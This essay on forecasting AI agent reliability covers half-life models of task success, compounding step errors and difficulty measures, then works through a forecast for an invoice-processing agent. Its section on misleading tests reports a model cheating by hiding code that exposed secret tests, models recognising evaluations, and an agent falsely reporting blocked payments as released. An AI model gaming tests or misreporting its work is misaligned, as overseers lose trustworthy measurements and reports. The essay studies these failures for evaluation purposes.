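Let h be the failure rate per hour of human time. If we divide a task of t hours into n short pieces, the agent gets through all of them with probability (1 − ht/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−ht) as the pieces get shorter. The half-life T is the task length at which this probability is one half, so h = (log 2)/T, and

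success at length t = 2^(−t/T).

An agent with a half-life of 10 hours would succeed on 50% of 10-hour tasks, 25% of 20-hour tasks and 12.5% of 30-hour tasks. Rearranging the formula gives the longest task on which it reaches a success rate s, t = T log₂(1/s). That is about 3.2 hours for 80% success (10 × 0.322) and about 9 minutes for 99% success (10 × 0.0145 hours). This agent might therefore be reliable enough to release payments unsupervised only on jobs that take a person a few minutes.

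The rule is plausible if a long task is a series of smaller ones and failing any of them means failing the whole task. It is also easy to test, because doubling a task's length should square the success rate. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time at one length should succeed 49% of the time at twice that length.

### Where the half-life model fits badly

Ord has since abandoned the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, describes an analysis by Gus Hamilton that added a second parameter, k, to the curve. In terms of the half-life, it becomes

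success at length t = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

This is the original rule when k = 1, and when k is below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table compares the three curves for a half-life of 10 hours.

| Human time for the task | Constant failure rate | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
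|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

At the same half-life, people would do better than agents on very long tasks and worse on short ones. Newer models had longer half-lives but about the same k, so they hadn't become more like people in this respect.

An agent's failure rate can fall during a task even if the agent doesn't get better as it works. Suppose that half of all tasks suit the agent, with a half-life of 20 hours, and the other half don't, with a half-life of 2 hours. The failure rate is constant within each group, but the agent succeeds on 51% of five-hour tasks overall and 37% of ten-hour tasks. If the failure rate were constant across all tasks, the five-hour result would predict only 26% success at ten hours. The rate is higher because the ten-hour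 successes come almost entirely from the tasks that suit the agent. GPT-5's results fit this explanation, since it always completed many tasks and never completed many others.

The same reasoning might explain some of the difference between people and agents. METR hired many people of varying skill, while every attempt by an agent comes from the same model. Mixing stronger and weaker workers would lower the human k even if each person's failure rate were fairly constant. This is speculative, but if it is right, the human curve describes the group rather than how any one person tires or recovers during a long job.

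Time horizons are hardest to estimate at the success rates that matter most for business. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. Ord concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report them because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

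Figures from real work also show a slower decline than the half-life rule predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks from the company's researchers without anyone stepping in. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Under the half-life rule, doubling the task length squares the success rate, which would give only 21% for the longer tasks. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, and the rule would give 5% for the longer tasks. However, researchers may delegate a six-hour task only when they think the agent can handle it, which would make the decline look gentler. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so better agents don't account for all of the improvement.

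Success on these real tasks was far below what METR's measure suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated leading models' 80% horizon from benchmark scores and compared it with the companies' internal data. For the same models, the benchmark-based figure was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the benchmarks implied a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out to about 12 minutes.

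This is compatible with a success rate of 46% on tasks of about three hours, because a slowly falling curve can combine decent results on long tasks with poor reliability on short ones. Fitting Hamilton's curve to OpenAI's two October rates gives a k of about 0.4 and an 80% horizon of about ten minutes. This fit isn't independent support for Naam's figure, since both use OpenAI's data, and it extends the curve far below the task lengths it was fitted to.

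Critics of Naam's comparison point out that some real tasks may be impossible. If no one could carry out 15% of requests as written, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would then depend as much on the quality of the requests as on the agent. But a badly written request still leaves the company using the agent with a failed job.

### Small errors over many steps

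Human time is a stand-in for what an agent actually does, which is to take one step after another. If every step has to be right and each succeeds with probability p, the agent has an even chance of completing

n = (log 0.5)/(log p)

steps. This is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. A test of single steps would barely distinguish an agent that is 99% accurate from one that is 99.5% accurate, yet the second can do jobs twice as long.

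Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make this point in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and then test whether step accuracy stays constant. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. On every turn, the model had to look up some of the words and add their numbers to a running total, which required no planning. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than small ones, even when the small ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

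Accuracy fell as the job went on, partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes. The researchers rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at a later point. The more errors the history contained, the more likely the model was to make another. Making the models larger didn't by itself remove this effect. Models that reasoned before answering didn't show it and could carry out far more steps in a single turn.

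Training on text prediction may explain this effect. A model learns to continue text in the same style, so after reading its own mistakes it may continue like a careless writer. If so, the effect is partly inherited from human writing, although few people would add up a column less accurately after reading some wrong totals. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing the training text.

Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 5% afterwards. Over 100 steps, it makes 2.5 mistakes on average, compared with 1 if the rate had stayed at 1%. The chance of a perfect run is 37% in both cases, because the higher rate applies only after the first mistake. The increase in the error rate therefore doesn't affect the success rate if a single error ruins the job. It matters when a job can survive a few mistakes, or when someone has to repair the result.

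A rising error rate after mistakes is compatible with the falling failure rate in METR's data because the two measures are different. METR's curve compares tasks of different lengths, which also differ in kind, while Sinha and colleagues followed the same simple task from turn to turn. An agent could become less accurate during each job and still fail the long jobs in a test suite less often than a constant failure rate would predict.

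Most leading agents now reason before they act, so the effect is probably weaker in them than in the models that failed this test. But an agent that reasons well in a toy task with a clear running total may still miss that it opened the wrong invoice ten steps earlier. A developer can check this by starting the agent halfway through a job, once with a clean history and once with a mistake in it.

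### What people find hard

Time is only one aspect of difficulty. A job can take a person all day because it is tedious, or five minutes because they already know an obscure rule. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) tested a more direct measure. It compared how hard people found questions in arithmetic, anagrams, geography, science and reorganising information with how often language models answered them correctly.

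Models made more mistakes on questions that people found harder, but no range of questions was so easy that people could safely stop checking the answers. Larger models and those with more training on human feedback improved most on hard questions. They also declined fewer questions, so they gave wrong answers where earlier models had given none. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones. These models were much weaker than those of 2026 and mostly answered without reasoning first, so the error rates are out of date. The study still gives good reason not to assume that an agent that handles a hard case can also handle an easy one.

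ADeLe, a later method from some of the same researchers, replaces the single difficulty scale with 18 scales, each for something a question demands, such as attention, subject knowledge or quantitative reasoning. A language model rates the question on every scale using written guidelines. The researchers then work out how much of each demand a model can handle and use this profile to predict its success on new questions.

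In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), these predictions beat those of other automated predictors, particularly on kinds of question the predictor hadn't seen before. Microsoft, whose researchers took part, put the accuracy at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. But for a model that is right 80% of the time, always predicting success would already be 80% accurate. The questions could also be answered in one go, so the method's value for jobs with fifty steps is still uncertain.

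The best evidence on predicting agents' failures concerns how long tasks take people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes a person. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but it hardly mattered between about 2 and 30 minutes. A task that took a person 25 minutes was little harder for these models than one that took 3 minutes. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is thus a much smaller achievement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

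Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's method did. But those results came from the same suite of software tasks, so they don't test how well the curves predict performance on other kinds of work. The flat stretch is a particular problem for predicting performance on office tasks, many of which take a clerk between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a company could learn little about an agent's chance of success from its staff's timesheets.

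Agents' success rates can also differ greatly between two tasks of similar length because the tasks need different skills. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. Length alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Reward may contribute, because checkable tasks are easier to practise, but so could the amount of relevant text in the records.

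Agents are also weak at tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from METR's November update. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent's time horizon on software tasks is therefore a poor predictor of how it will settle a disagreement with a supplier.

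In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure four aspects of reliability instead of a single success rate: how consistent an agent is between attempts, how well it copes with small changes to a task, how predictable its failures are and how much damage they do. They found that agents had become much more capable but only slightly more reliable. Their results come from two existing benchmarks, so they don't show how well any of these measures would predict success on a new kind of job. But a company could measure all four on its own tasks.

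### When tests mislead

Even a test made from the right tasks can give a wrong forecast. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. For example, it hid code in preliminary submissions that revealed a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

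| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | – |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. The cheating may have been a more useful finding for someone deciding whether to use the agent, because an agent that looks for a way round the test might also look for a way round a blocked payment. But METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, so the rate at work may differ from the rate in the test.

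The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a model often considered that it might be in an evaluation. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour at work.

Test tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR's tasks have clear instructions and can be scored automatically, and agents did worse on the messier ones. Their results also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. An invoice agent could pass a test that checks the ledger but still write a confusing note and annoy a supplier.

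Past work can provide more realistic tests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex. The model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A smaller company could run a similar test on a few hundred old cases, provided the agent can't find the original clerk's solution in the archive.

### A forecast for an invoice agent

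Suppose a company plans to give 1,000 overdue-invoice cases a month to copies of one agent. A clerk spends 20 minutes on a typical case, and the agent has a 50% time horizon of 10 hours. All the numbers in this forecast are illustrative.

Human time alone gives a wide range of predicted failures. With a constant failure rate, the agent would fail in 23 of the 1,000 cases, and with k at 0.6 it would fail in 86. If a newcomer would need an hour per case, the figures rise to 67 and 160. The calculation treats the cases as separate short tasks rather than one long task. METR makes the same distinction, explaining that a thousand one-hour maths problems are not a thousand-hour task.

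The company can't tell from these figures which payments to check. It could learn more by replaying old cases in a copy of its accounting system, adding deliberately difficult ones, and looking at each kind of failure separately. The ranges in brackets show how far chance alone would usually move each count.

| Likely failure | Expected source | Evidence to collect beforehand | Forecast for a month | Result that would prove the source wrong |
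|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a price in an old message without asking purchasing | Human record | How often the clerks did this, and how often the agent does it in replayed cases | 90 of 200 cases with such a price (76–104) | A copy trained on records of careful clerks does it just as often |
| Reports a payment as released when it is still blocked | Reward | Reports compared with logs, in versions saved before and during reinforcement learning | 10 of 50 cases that can't be finished (5–15) | False reports were equally common before reinforcement learning |
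| Enters the wrong amount from a poor scan | Missing skill | The same invoices as scans and as typed text | 8 of 100 poor scans (3–13) | The agent makes as many errors with typed text |
| Makes a mistake in a statement listing 40 invoices | Length | Similar statements with 10, 20 and 40 invoices | 11 of 20 statements (7–15) | Success is about the same at all three lengths |
| Pays twice after a supplier changes its invoice numbers | Shared error | The same case given to many copies and to a different model | 60 double payments in one month of the year, none in the others | Only a few copies make the mistake, or the copies make different ones |

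A count outside its range would suggest that the forecast was wrong about how often the failure happens, even if it was right about the source. Each range is the expected number plus or minus two standard deviations. For old prices, the range is 90 ± 2√(200 × 0.45 × 0.55), or 76 to 104. The calculation assumes that cases are independent, but copies of one agent tend to make the same mistakes, so the real ranges should be wider.

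The old-price failure is the easiest to predict from the company's human records. If the clerks asked purchasing in only 40% of these cases, an agent fine-tuned on their work might start out asking about as often. If the developer plans more reinforcement learning, the expected number of successful groups would roughly indicate whether the agent will learn to ask. Most skipped questions do no harm. If one in ten of the old prices is wrong, the 90 skipped questions lead to 9 wrong payments.

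The company would need the developer's help with the false reports, because it usually can't get saved versions of a commercial model. It could still count the false reports itself by comparing each report with the log. It should include plenty of cases that can't be finished, such as ones where nobody in purchasing replies.

Giving the agent the same document as a poor scan and as typed text shows whether the scan is causing its errors. If it enters the right amount from the text and the wrong one from the scan, the problem is in reading the image. As with the invented bills, people's mistakes would be a poor guide here.

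The forecast for long statements is calculated from step accuracy. If each invoice takes four steps and the agent gets 99.5% of steps right, it should complete 82% of statements with 10 invoices, 67% of those with 20 and 45% of those with 40. If the agent does worse than this on the longest statements, its own earlier errors may be making later ones more likely. The company could avoid much of the problem by treating the 40 invoices as 40 separate jobs. Some errors would remain, but one mistake would no longer affect the rest of the statement.

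The forecast for an ordinary month is 38 failed cases: 9 wrong payments caused by old prices, 10 false reports, 8 misread amounts and 11 faulty statements. For the month when a supplier changes its invoice numbers, the forecast is 98 failed cases.

Rare failures are harder to forecast. To be reasonably sure that a failure happens in less than 1% of cases, the company would have to test about 300 different cases and see none, because an agent that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing them all. Running 30 cases ten times each wouldn't be enough because, as GPT-5's results suggest, an agent may succeed every time on one case and fail every time on another that looks much the same.

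The company should also check whether this detail improves its predictions. Before an ordinary month starts, it could write down a probability of failure for each case. After the month ends, it could calculate the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. A lower score is better. If the agent fails in 38 cases, a flat forecast of 3.8% for every case would score 0.037, and the detailed forecast would score about 0.029 if its probabilities were right. If the detailed forecast scored no better than the flat one, sorting failures by their source would not have helped to predict them.

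The same method could test how much the clerks' mistakes help predict the agent's. The company would make one forecast from the type of case and the time a clerk needs, and another that also uses the clerks' error rate on each type. The second forecast should be more accurate on old prices, where the agent may have copied the clerks, but probably not on scans.
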